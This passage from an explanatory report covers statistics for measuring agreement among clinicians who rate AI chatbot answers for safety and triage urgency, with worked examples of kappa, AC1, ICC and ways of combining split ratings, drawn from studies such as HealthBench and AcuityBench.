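Other ways of combining scores lose the same information. The median of 5, 5 and 1 is 5, so a lone objection disappears. Under a majority vote like the one Yu and colleagues used, an answer that two of five clinicians consider unsafe counts as safe. Scoring several answers together carries a similar risk. In one part of *Beyond accuracy* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and Liu collected three related questions from each of 120 women who had recently given birth, and clinicians gave one set of scores to the three answers a chatbot gave each woman. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a serious omission in one answer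 could affect the scores less if the other two were adequate.

Three additional figures make dangerous answers visible:

- the full distribution, meaning how many outputs got each score
- the worst rating that each output got from any reviewer
- the share of outputs that at least one reviewer rated unsafe

The last figure depends on the number of reviewers. If each reviewer mistakenly flags 2% of safe outputs, independently of the others, three reviewers will flag about 6% between them and five will flag nearly 10%. A team therefore can't fairly compare this figure across studies with panels of different sizes. A flag from only one reviewer is just a reason to read the answer again. Kara and Işık treat theirs as a screening result, since the other two surgeons did not agree with it and nobody established that either answer was harmful.

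### Two reviewers and 100 outputs

The simplest measure of disagreement is percent agreement, the share of outputs that two reviewers put in the same category. If two reviewers judge 100 outputs safe or unsafe, their percent agreement is the number they both call safe plus the number they both call unsafe.

| | Second reviewer: safe | Second reviewer: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: safe | 94 | 2 | 96 |
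| First reviewer: unsafe | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

They agree on 94 + 1 = 95 outputs, or 95%. But two people who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they never read the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find chance agreement, imagine that each reviewer hands out the same number of flags as before but at random. Both would say "safe" for 0.96 × 0.97 = 93.12% of outputs and "unsafe" for 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.12%, which makes 93.24% together. Only 6.76 percentage points are left for the reviewers to gain by reading, and they gained 1.76 of them:

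kappa = (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.26

Kappa is low because the reviewers barely agreed about which outputs were unsafe. Of the six outputs that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only one. If they had instead agreed that 48 of the 100 outputs were safe and 47 were unsafe, and still disagreed on five, agreement would still have been 95%, but chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.90.

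This drop in kappa when one category dominates is called the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* puts the point at which it tends to appear at about 60% of cases in one category, which most safety ratings exceed, and recommends a different statistic, Gwet's AC1. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two categories, and with q as the average share of outputs that the reviewers flag, it is:

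chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × q × (1 − q)

Here q is the average of 4% and 3%, or 0.035, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.068. AC1 is then (0.95 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068) = 0.95. AC1's chance term is largest, at 0.5, when reviewers flag half the outputs. It shrinks towards zero as flags become rare, whereas kappa's chance term grows towards 1. Under kappa, chance could therefore account for nearly all of the 94 outputs that both reviewers called safe, but under AC1 it could account for very few.

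Both numbers are correct, but AC1 can mislead when the aim is to catch unsafe outputs. If the second reviewer were replaced by someone who ticked "safe" every time without reading, the two reviewers would disagree only on the four outputs the first reviewer flags. Agreement would rise to 96% and AC1 to 0.96, while kappa would fall to 0. A team that reported only AC1 would have no sign that the second reviewer had contributed nothing.

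When flags are rare, kappa depends heavily on a handful of outputs. If the second reviewer had also flagged one of the three outputs that only the first flagged, kappa would have been 0.48. If the second reviewer had missed the one output that both flagged, kappa would have been −0.03, slightly worse than chance. For rare dangers, the four counts in the table are more useful than either coefficient, and "of the six outputs flagged, both reviewers flagged one" is easier to understand.

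The diabetic kidney disease study suggests that rare flags need not lead to a low kappa. Its clinicians reached a kappa of 0.854 on safety, although the majority vote flagged only 12% of answers. If individual clinicians flagged answers at about the same rate, any two of them agreed on about 97% of answers. That is only slightly more than the 95% in the example, but the clinicians agreed much more on which answers were unsafe.

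### When kappa cannot be calculated

If both reviewers put every output in one category, chance agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* (2026), where Karaca, Başer and colleagues had two surgeons rate 120 chatbot answers about complications of removing wisdom teeth. The answers were for specialists, not patients, but the statistical problem would be the same for a triage tool.

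Both surgeons judged that all 120 answers recognised the complication, so agreement was 100% and kappa could not be calculated. Karaca and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as proof of perfect reliability. The scenarios often named the complication or strongly hinted at it, and because neither surgeon found an answer that missed it, the ratings could not show whether they would have agreed on a miss.

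For harmful recommendations, the same surgeons had a kappa of 1.000. Both had flagged the same answer, which advised stopping the blood thinner warfarin immediately and only then mentioned consulting the prescriber. If one surgeon had missed it, they would still have agreed on 119 of 120 answers, but kappa would have fallen from 1 to 0. Karaca and colleagues warn against reading much into the perfect score.

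### More than two reviewers

Fleiss's kappa extends the calculation to larger panels. For each output, it uses the share of reviewer pairs that agree. If three of five reviewers say "unsafe" and two say "safe", four of the ten possible pairs agree (three on "unsafe" and one on "safe"), so agreement on that output is 40%. The average over all outputs is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of each category's squared share of all ratings. Different people can review different outputs, but each output needs the same number of ratings.

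Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, used it on 2,800 answers. Twenty-eight AI systems had each answered 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay, using an extract from a clinical note. Three medical students from a pool of 26 rated each answer on three qualities, each with three labels:

- whether it answered the question (yes, partially or no)
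- whether it used evidence from the note (yes, no or refuted by the note)
- whether it used general medical knowledge (yes, no or conflicting, which covers incorrect knowledge)

The AC1 values below are calculated from the published label counts and pairwise agreement. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives the chance term for AC1 with more than two categories as the sum of q × (1 − q) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.

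| Quality | All three students agree | Average agreement between pairs | Kappa, three labels | Kappa, yes or no | AC1, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 40.2% | 58.1% | 0.347 | 0.545 | 0.38 |
| Uses the note | 66.0% | 76.5% | 0.222 | 0.236 | 0.72 |
| Uses general knowledge | 45.0% | 62.2% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 0.51 |

Soni and Demner-Fushman report kappas from 0.159 to 0.347 in their text, all for the original three-label scale. For the yes-or-no version, they counted "partially" as "yes" in the first row. Kappa rose to 0.545, so much of the disagreement there was about whether an answer was full or partial. In the other two rows, they counted "refuted" and "conflicting" as "no", and kappa hardly changed. Counting them this way groups answers that contradict the note with answers that don't use it, so the yes-or-no kappas are a poor measure of agreement on dangerous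 errors.

The students agreed most often about use of the note, but kappa is higher for whether the answer addressed the question. Of the ratings for use of the note, 83% were "yes", which raises chance agreement to 70%. The ratings for addressing the question were more evenly spread, and chance agreement was 36%. AC1 is highest for use of the note, so which of the two judgments appears more consistent depends on the statistic used.

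The students' ratings could still be used to rank the 28 systems despite low agreement on individual answers. When the students rated whether an answer addressed the question, using one rating per answer ranked the systems in nearly the same order as using all three (a tau of 0.96). The rankings match partly because they share some ratings, but each system's score is also an average over 100 answers, so many individual disagreements cancel out. This averaging doesn't help when one person's rating decides whether a particular answer reaches a patient.

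### When the size of a disagreement matters

Cohen's and Fleiss's kappas treat every disagreement as equally bad. On a four-level triage scale, though, two reviewers who choose "emergency department now" and "doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours" are much closer than two who choose "emergency department now" and "stay at home". Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

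With linear weights, each disagreement counts as the number of levels between the two ratings. Quadratic weights use the square of that number, so a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

Suppose two reviewers each sort 20 outputs into four triage levels. They agree on 16, four at each level, and disagree on the other four. If all four disagreements are between the two most urgent levels, and each reviewer chooses the more urgent level twice, ordinary kappa is 0.73 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.92. If all four are between "stay at home" and "emergency department now", again divided evenly, ordinary kappa is still 0.73, but weighted kappa falls to 0.38. Karaca and colleagues used quadratic weights for a four-level rating of clinical risk. Their surgeons disagreed on one of 120 answers, giving a weighted kappa of 0.979.

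Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but works with any number of reviewers and any kind of scale. It also allows for missing ratings, so it suits studies where some outputs have two reviewers and others have four. Like kappa, it falls when one category dominates, and in the 100-output example it is also 0.26. It can only be calculated if some outputs have at least two ratings, which Tan and colleagues' study of visit preparation did not have.

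### Scores on a scale and the ICC

For numerical scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between reviewers + remaining variance)

The variance between reviewers comes from some being harsher than others overall. The remaining variance covers everything else, such as a reviewer who is harsh only about certain answers. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of answers to dental patients, gives the formula in the form that statistical software uses:

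ICC for one reviewer = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (R − 1) × MSE + R × (MSR − MSE) / n)

R is the number of reviewers and n is the number of outputs. The other three terms are mean squares, which measure variation between outputs (MSB), variation between reviewers (MSR) and the remaining variation (MSE).

If one reviewer scores four answers 5, 4, 2 and 5, and another scores them 4, 3, 1 and 4, the second reviewer is always one point lower. The mean squares are 4 between outputs, 2 between reviewers and 0 for the remainder, so the ICC is 4 / (4 + 2 × 2 / 4) = 0.80. An ordinary correlation would be 1, because a constant gap doesn't affect it.

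This ICC measures absolute agreement. Another version measures consistency, and would also be 1 here because both reviewers rank the answers identically. Consistency is enough for choosing the best of several tools. But if a tool must average 3.5 to pass, the team needs absolute agreement, because this tool passes with the first reviewer (4.0) and fails with the second (3.0). In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) urge researchers to report which version they used, because the versions give different results and an ICC is impossible to interpret without that information.

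### Why good answers can bring a low ICC

Now suppose the first reviewer scores four better answers 5, 5, 4 and 4, and the second scores them 4, 4, 3 and 3. The reviewers still disagree by one point on every answer, but the ICC falls from 0.80 to 0.40 because the answers differ less from one another, so disagreement makes up a larger share of the variation. Researchers call it a ceiling effect when scores bunch near the top of a scale and leave little room for differences.

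Zhao and colleagues' study shows this with real ratings. Three clinicians, each with more than 15 years' experience, rated ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 on three postpartum tasks. On 30 questions based on clinical guidelines, each asked three times, both chatbots scored well on safety, with means of 4.24 and 4.48 out of 5. But the ICC for safety was only 0.186 for a single clinician's ratings and 0.406 for the average of all three clinicians' ratings. For correctness, the ICC for the three-clinician average was 0.435, although the median rating of every ChatGPT answer was 4.

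On real questions from the 120 women, the chatbots' mean safety scores were much further apart (4.90 for ChatGPT and 3.35 for DeepSeek), and the ICC for one clinician rose to 0.740. On the same questions, both chatbots averaged at least 4 for readability, where the ICC was only 0.339. Zhao and colleagues treat the findings with poor reliability as exploratory. They suggest that the clinicians found it hard to tell good answers from slightly better ones on the guideline questions.

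The higher ICCs should also be read with some caution, because Zhao and colleagues calculated them for both chatbots together. In the third task, writing nursing care plans, the clinicians' median safety rating was 5 for every ChatGPT plan, while DeepSeek's plans averaged 3.61. The ICC for the average of three ratings was 0.841, probably in large part because of this difference between the chatbots. A developer testing one tool would not have that difference, and needs to know whether reviewers can tell the tool's bad answers from its good ones.

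In Kara and Işık's study of spinal surgery questions, 76.7% of accuracy ratings were the maximum of 4, and the ICC for one surgeon was 0.250. An ICC this low may mean that the surgeons disagreed only about whether good answers deserved a 3 or a 4, or that one of them saw a danger the others missed. Telling these apart requires looking at the individual scores. Agreement "within one point", which Vatanparvar and colleagues reported for PatientAgentBench, can overstate how well reviewers agree. If every score is a 4 or a 5, it is 100% even when the reviewers score at random.

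### One reviewer or the average of five

The average of several reviewers' scores is more reliable than a single reviewer's score because their individual quirks partly cancel out. Many studies therefore report the ICC of the average, which is higher than the single-reviewer ICC whenever the single-reviewer ICC is between 0 and 1.

In the diabetic kidney disease study, the ICC for accuracy was 0.647 for one clinician and 0.902 for the average of five. The second figure follows from the first. If the total variance in one clinician's scores is 1, then 0.647 comes from real differences between answers and 0.353 from the clinicians and error. Averaging five clinicians leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by five, to 0.071. The ICC of the average is therefore 0.647 / (0.647 + 0.071) = 0.90. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of reviewers, k:

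ICC of the average = k × ICC of one / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one)

For accuracy, the calculation is 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588 = 0.902. The clinicians' level of agreement is the same in both calculations.

| Study and quality | Reviewers | ICC for one reviewer | ICC for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, accuracy | 5 | 0.647 | 0.902 |
| Yu and colleagues, empathy | 5 | 0.552 | 0.860 |
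| Kara and Işık, safety | 3 | 0.246 | 0.494 |
| Zhao and colleagues, safety on guideline questions | 3 | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Zhao and colleagues, safety on real questions | 3 | 0.740 | 0.895 |

Which ICC to use depends on who will check the answers. If five clinicians will rate every answer and the team will act on their average, the ICC for accuracy is 0.902. If a hospital will have one nephrologist check each answer, it is 0.647, which means that about a third of the variation in that person's scores comes from something other than the accuracy of the answers. The five-clinician averages for accuracy and empathy meet the minimum ICC of 0.75 that Yu and colleagues considered acceptable, but a single clinician's scores for either do not.

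A large enough panel can make almost any ICC look good. With the 0.186 that Zhao and colleagues found for safety, about 40 similar clinicians would average out to 0.90, although any two of them would disagree as much as before. When a study reports only the averaged figure, readers can reverse the formula:

ICC of one = ICC of the average / (k − (k − 1) × ICC of the average)

Karaca and colleagues report ICCs only for the average of two surgeons' ratings of overall quality, from 0.904 to 0.930 depending on the chatbot. These correspond to about 0.82 to 0.87 for a single surgeon, which is still high. This conversion assumes that the reviewers are interchangeable, so it can't be used to estimate how reliable a less experienced reviewer's ratings would be.

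### Choosing a statistic and reading its label

The kind of rating and the number of reviewers narrow the choice.

| Statistic | Ratings it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, two reviewers or an average over pairs | Makes no allowance for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, two reviewers | Falls when one category dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered levels, two reviewers | Depends on the choice of weights |
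| Fleiss's kappa | Unordered categories, same number of ratings for each output | Ignores order and can't handle missing ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale, any number of reviewers, missing ratings allowed | Doesn't separate a harsh reviewer from random disagreement |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories, two or more reviewers (AC2 for ordered levels) | Can stay high when reviewers disagree about every rare case |
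| ICC | Numerical scores, two or more reviewers | Falls when the outputs are all alike |

Geijer and colleagues note that no measure is perfect and suggest reporting two or more. If the measures conflict, as kappa and AC1 do in the 100-output example, the team should go back to the counts.

Researchers often add a verbal label to these statistics. Labels for kappa usually come from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists its categories as poor for values of zero or below, slight for values above zero and up to 0.20, fair for 0.21 to 0.40, moderate for 0.41 to 0.60, substantial for 0.61 to 0.80 and almost perfect above 0.80. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. For the ICC, Zhao and colleagues and Kara and Işık used a scale by Koo and Li, which labels values below 0.50 poor, 0.50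 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and above 0.90 excellent.

Researchers also apply the labels loosely. Soni and Demner-Fushman call their kappas of 0.159 to 0.347 "moderate", although they are slight or fair on the Landis and Koch scale. Yu and colleagues call their 0.854 "substantial", although it falls one band higher. The choice of statistic can also change the label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters' diagnoses of a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is moderate, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be substantial. Geijer and colleagues advise against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1. On Koo and Li's scale, the reliability of the accuracy ratings for diabetic kidney disease is "moderate" for one clinician and "excellent" for the average of five.

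## Why do clinicians disagree about the same answer, and what is done about it?

Kappa and the ICC measure how much reviewers disagree but can't be used alone to explain why. One reviewer may be stricter than another, or the two may interpret a vague criterion differently. The case may leave out a fact they need, or there may be no settled medical answer. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, training reviewers won't help if they disagree because a patient's message omits the patient's age.

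HealthBench, the set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, offers a large public record of such disagreements. Each of its criteria can add or subtract up to 10 points from an answer's score. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used part of HealthBench to test Google's AI Overviews, reports a median of 12 criteria per answer, with about 30% of all criteria describing content to avoid. Besides the criteria for single conversations, HealthBench has 34 that apply to many, including one on referring emergencies to emergency care. OpenAI had physicians judge whether AI answers met these 34 criteria and published the judgments.

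### 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, used these judgments to look for the causes of disagreement. In their analysis, a case is one AI answer checked against one criterion, which each physician marks as met or not met. The data cover 29,511 cases, 186 physicians and 60,896 judgments.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 35% disagreement. By a rough calculation, that gives a kappa a little under 0.4. They disagreed least on whether an answer expressed suitable uncertainty (19.2%). They disagreed most on whether it asked for missing information (30.0%) and whether it handled emergency referral properly (25.8%), both of which matter a great deal for triage.

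Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the marks into three parts.

| Source | Share of variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others on every case |
| Criterion | 15.8% | AI answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

The 2.4% means the physicians were about equally strict overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians whose marking was unusual, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

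When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement itself, the criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. The criterion's 15.8% is not a share of the disagreement, because a criterion that nearly every answer meets raises that figure even if all the physicians agree.

They go too far in interpreting the whole remainder as disagreement specific to the case. Their model had no term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed. The published figures allow a rough split between the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two marks that differ have a variance of 0.5 and two that match have none. About 22% of pairs differed, which gives an average of 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement within cases therefore makes up about 61% of the variance, including the 2.4% from general strictness.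 Of the remainder's 81.8 percentage points, about 58 are disagreement and 23 are differences between answers on which the physicians agreed. General strictness still explains only about 4% of the disagreement, which supports the finding that harsh reviewers are not the main cause.

The data also can't separate two possible sources of the 58 points of disagreement. A physician may have a lasting reason to be strict about a particular answer, or might have marked it differently on another day. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians gave a mark, so nearly every split is one against one, with no majority to suggest which of them is unusual. Separating the two sources would require giving the same physician the same case twice, which nobody did for HealthBench. Physicians' inconsistency with themselves could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same breast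 biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) only 53% of the time.

When the researchers added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, it accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously attributed to the criterion. Physicians' personal readings of particular criteria therefore seem to matter more than their overall strictness, which is useful to know when training reviewers.

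### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

Physicians rarely disagreed about very good answers. The disagreement rate was 1.9% for answers with more than 94% of marks "met" and 38.5% for answers with fewer than half "met". Borgohain and Mariathas describe an upside-down U, in which physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. The evidence for agreement is stronger for good answers, because the lowest group mixes very bad answers with mediocre ones. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since physicians can't split often on an answer that has almost no "not met" marks. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case's own marks out of the quality measure, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement.

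Their most useful comparison covers 8,526 cases for which a separate group process among physicians had already labelled the conversation by type of uncertainty.

| Conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

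The odds of disagreement are the share of cases where clinicians disagree divided by the share where they don't. The odds are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 when context is missing and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 when there is no uncertainty. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of about 2.55.

True medical ambiguity made no clear difference to disagreement among physicians, though the confidence interval (0.82 to 1.25) leaves room for a modest effect in either direction. One likely reason is that physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled, and so agree that a good answer should include that uncertainty.

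The uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, because physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases with missing context and the label can't distinguish those cases from the ones on which they disagreed. The length and wording of a case predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance.

Rewriting the cases with missing context could still reduce disagreement substantially, despite the small share of variance. Physicians disagreed on about 19% of the 8,526 cases. If rewriting lowered the rate in cases with missing context to the 13.2% baseline, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, removing nearly a third of the disagreement. This assumes that missing context causes the disagreement, which a comparison of existing conversations can't prove.

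### Retraining reviewers, replacing them or rewriting cases

One person can matter a great deal in a small panel, although replacing the harshest physicians in a pool of 186 would have achieved almost nothing. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists scored eight qualities from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for a single psychiatrist. On how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. Any average for that quality therefore depends heavily on whether the stricter psychiatrist is on the panel.

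The two studies conflict less than they seem to. HealthBench physicians answered yes or no to a stated criterion, while the psychiatrists used broad rating scales that left more room for personal standards. A clinician's strictness about one quality also has little effect on a measure of overall strictness.

Retraining is most likely to help when reviewers read a criterion differently. If half of a panel thinks a warning in the last line counts as "refers appropriately" and the other half doesn't, a practice round will reveal the difference and the team can rewrite the criterion. Training can't supply information missing from the case, such as how long a patient has had chest pain.

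If the missing fact was left out of the case by accident, the team can add it. Otherwise, it is better to leave the patient's message incomplete, so the team can check whether the tool notices the gap and asks about it, and to write down what a good answer does, for example "asks how long the pain has lasted before recommending a level of care".

Without such a criterion, clinicians can differ widely on what counts as a proper response. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and had four AI models reply. Two independent clinicians then judged 50 of the replies. One thought 52% handled the missing information appropriately, and the other thought 70% did. Some of the deletions were poor tests, because the question was still answerable or the task was clerical. But the clinicians were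 just as far apart, at 46% and 68%, on the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that the deletion had removed something clinically important.

Narrower criteria might reduce disagreement more than the HealthBench analysis suggests, because that analysis covers only the 34 shared criteria. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), AI graders agreed with one another much more often on criteria written for a single conversation than on the shared ones. Nobody has yet made the same comparison with HealthBench's physicians.

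### Five emergency physicians for each case

Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, studied disagreement about urgency alone. They collected 914 cases from five public sources, including HealthBench, patients' Reddit posts, and the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health test. They used that test's four urgency levels, from A (stay at home) to D (emergency department now). They carried over existing labels for 247 cases and recruited 20 emergency physicians to rate the rest. Five physicians rated each of these cases without seeing the others' ratings.

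A physician could choose one level, choose two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable, or vote to remove a case that gave too little information. The team took the middle rating as the answer. To measure disagreement, it squared the number of levels between each pair of physicians' ratings, then averaged the results over all pairs. A rating of "C or D" counted as agreeing with both C and D. The team classed a case as ambiguous if the average was above 0.75.

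| Five ratings | Average distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, "C or D", D, D | 0.4 | Consensus on "C or D" |
| C, C, D, D, D | 0.6 | Consensus on D |
| B, C, C, D, D | 1.4 | Ambiguous |
| B, D, D, D, D | 1.6 | Ambiguous |

Squaring gives distant ratings more weight, so a single physician two levels away is enough to make a case ambiguous. But a split between two neighbouring levels never reaches 0.75. If three physicians choose the emergency department and two choose a doctor in the next day or two, the case therefore counts as consensus, and D becomes the only correct answer. When the consensus cases are used to measure under-triage, some of the "clear" emergencies may be ones that divided the panel three to two.

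Physicians rated and kept 667 cases. They reached consensus on 450, and the other 217 were ambiguous. In 70 of the ambiguous cases, at least one physician would have kept the patient at home and another would have sent the patient to the emergency department. Reddit posts were ambiguous more often (37%) than the rated HealthBench cases (27%). All 20 physicians worked in emergency medicine, and Linzmayer and colleagues note that physicians in other specialties might set the thresholds differently.

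On consensus cases with a single correct triage level, the 12 models tested in April 2026 chose that level between 53% and 85% of the time. All 12 under-triaged more when they replied in ordinary conversation instead of picking a letter. For Claude Opus 4.7, under-triage rose from 7% to about 25%. A common fault was to open with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and mention emergency care only further down. Reviewers therefore need to rate the message the patient will read, since a model can choose the right letter and still write a message that plays down the urgency.

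For ambiguous cases, Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the physicians' answers. They ran every case five times and measured how many levels, on average, the model's answers would have to move to match the physicians'. If the physicians chose B, C, C, D and D, and the model chose D all five times, one of its answers would have to move two levels and two would have to move one, giving a distance of 4 / 5 = 0.8. The models' average distances ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

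The models were also overconfident. When the team pooled the answers of three leading models, more than half fell on a single level in 91% of the ambiguous cases. The physicians' ratings were that concentrated in only 8%. The gap is a useful warning about overconfidence, but matching the physicians' spread of ratings would be a poor target for a triage tool. A tool could match it perfectly by giving patients with identical symptoms different advice, telling one in five to see a doctor within weeks and sending two in five to the emergency department.

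### Ways to combine split ratings

When reviewers disagree, the team can label an output unsafe if most reviewers call it unsafe (a majority vote) or if even one does (a single veto). This choice can change a study's findings. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), which rated answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, reported a higher rate of bias when one vote was enough than when a majority was required.

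Adjudication settles disagreements through discussion or another reviewer. In a study described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, two paediatricians reviewed AI drafts and a third resolved their differences. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had two critical care clinicians score two triage tools from 1 to 6. The team adjudicated only the pairs of scores that were at least three points apart, which were 21 of 1,040 (2.0%), and averaged the rest. This saves time, but a 5 and a 3 become a 4 without discussion, even if a clinician gave the 3 because the tool missed a danger sign.

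An adjudicator's answer is also an opinion. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 20 of the cases that most divided their panel to an outside emergency physician, who saw the panel's ratings before choosing a level. The physician's choice matched the panel's middle rating in only 6 of the 20. A different adjudicator might have changed many of the "correct" answers again. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) describes an alternative in which a core panel rated the answers and other physicians added ratings where needed, so no single physician decided the labels.

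The team can also accept a range of answers, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did for half of their ChatGPT Health vignettes. But this can hide a model's tendency to choose the more urgent or less urgent answer. AcuityBench accepted two urgency levels for some cases. When the models chose one of the accepted levels, GPT-4.1 chose the less urgent one 63% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent one 75% of the time. All of these answers would get full marks, so the team should also report which end of the range a tool tends to choose.

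Finally, the team can keep every rating. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues for this using the example of bone marrow cells, where nobody can tell that a cell was borderline once it has a single label. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends accuracy measures that account for the share of experts who chose each label. *STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates how strict each reviewer is before combining the votes. These methods suit research and comparisons between tools, but someone must still decide whether a particular output may go to a patient.

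### Three reviewers and 1,000 outputs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe. Three reviewers each read all 1,000, catching 80% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. For now, assume their mistakes are independent.

A majority catches an unsafe output if all three reviewers flag it or exactly two do:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

A single veto misses it only if all three miss it:

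1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

Replacing 80% with 5% in the same formulas gives the rate of wrong flags, which is 0.7% under majority rule and 14.3% if one reviewer can veto an answer.

| Rule | Unsafe outputs caught, of 50 | Safe outputs wrongly flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 (80%) | 48 (5%) |
| Majority of three | 45 (89.6%) | 7 (0.7%) |
| Any single veto | 50 (99.2%) | 135 (14.3%) |
| Single veto, then a fourth reviewer decides alone | 40 (79.4%) | 7 (0.7%) |

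The majority misses fewer unsafe outputs than one reviewer and wrongly flags fewer safe ones. The veto misses almost nothing, but about 73% of the outputs it flags are safe. If a missed emergency could kill someone and a wrong flag takes only a few minutes of rereading, 135 wrong flags may be acceptable. For a criterion such as clarity, they would be a waste of time.

The last row shows how adjudication can undo the benefit of a veto. If a fourth reviewer, no better than the others, decides alone on every flagged output, that person will wrongly clear a fifth of the unsafe ones. The team would then need more than 3,000 readings to catch about as many unsafe outputs as a single reviewer. Whoever checks the flags needs more time, the objecting reviewer's reasons and the relevant guideline. They should clear an output only if they have a good argument against the objection.

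Adjudication can also save work. If two reviewers read every output and a third reads only those they disagree on, the results are the same as if all three had read everything and the majority decided, because the third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. The third reviewer would read about 106 outputs instead of 1,000.

### When reviewers share a blind spot

The weak point in these figures is that the reviewers' errors may not be independent. Three cardiologists may all overlook the same drug interaction, and most of the studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed used clinicians from a single specialty.

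Suppose that one in ten unsafe outputs contains a danger that nobody on the panel recognises. If each reviewer still catches 80% overall, they catch 88.9% of the other unsafe outputs. The majority then catches 86.9% of all unsafe outputs instead of 89.6%, and the veto catches 89.9% instead of 99.2%. The veto therefore misses about five of the 50 unsafe outputs, compared with less than one in the simple calculation. Adding reviewers with the same training would not catch those five, because they would not recognise the danger either.

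Shared habits affect wrong flags too. If the three reviewers always made the same mistakes, both rules would perform the same as one reviewer, catching 80% and wrongly flagging 5%. Using a majority vote would no longer reduce wrong flags, and using a veto would no longer increase catches.

Researchers have measured this more often in AI systems than in clinicians. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI answers to a medical exam question often agreed from the start, and on three sets of questions 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-written product labels, gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth, which it credits to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026):

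effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With 21 AI judges and a correlation of 0.36, the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Three clinicians with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.7, though the true figure for clinicians could be quite different. A team can check for shared errors by mixing outputs with known dangers into the sample and counting how many the whole panel misses. Adding a pharmacist or a nurse is likely to help more than adding another physician from the same department.

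### Error to remove or information to keep

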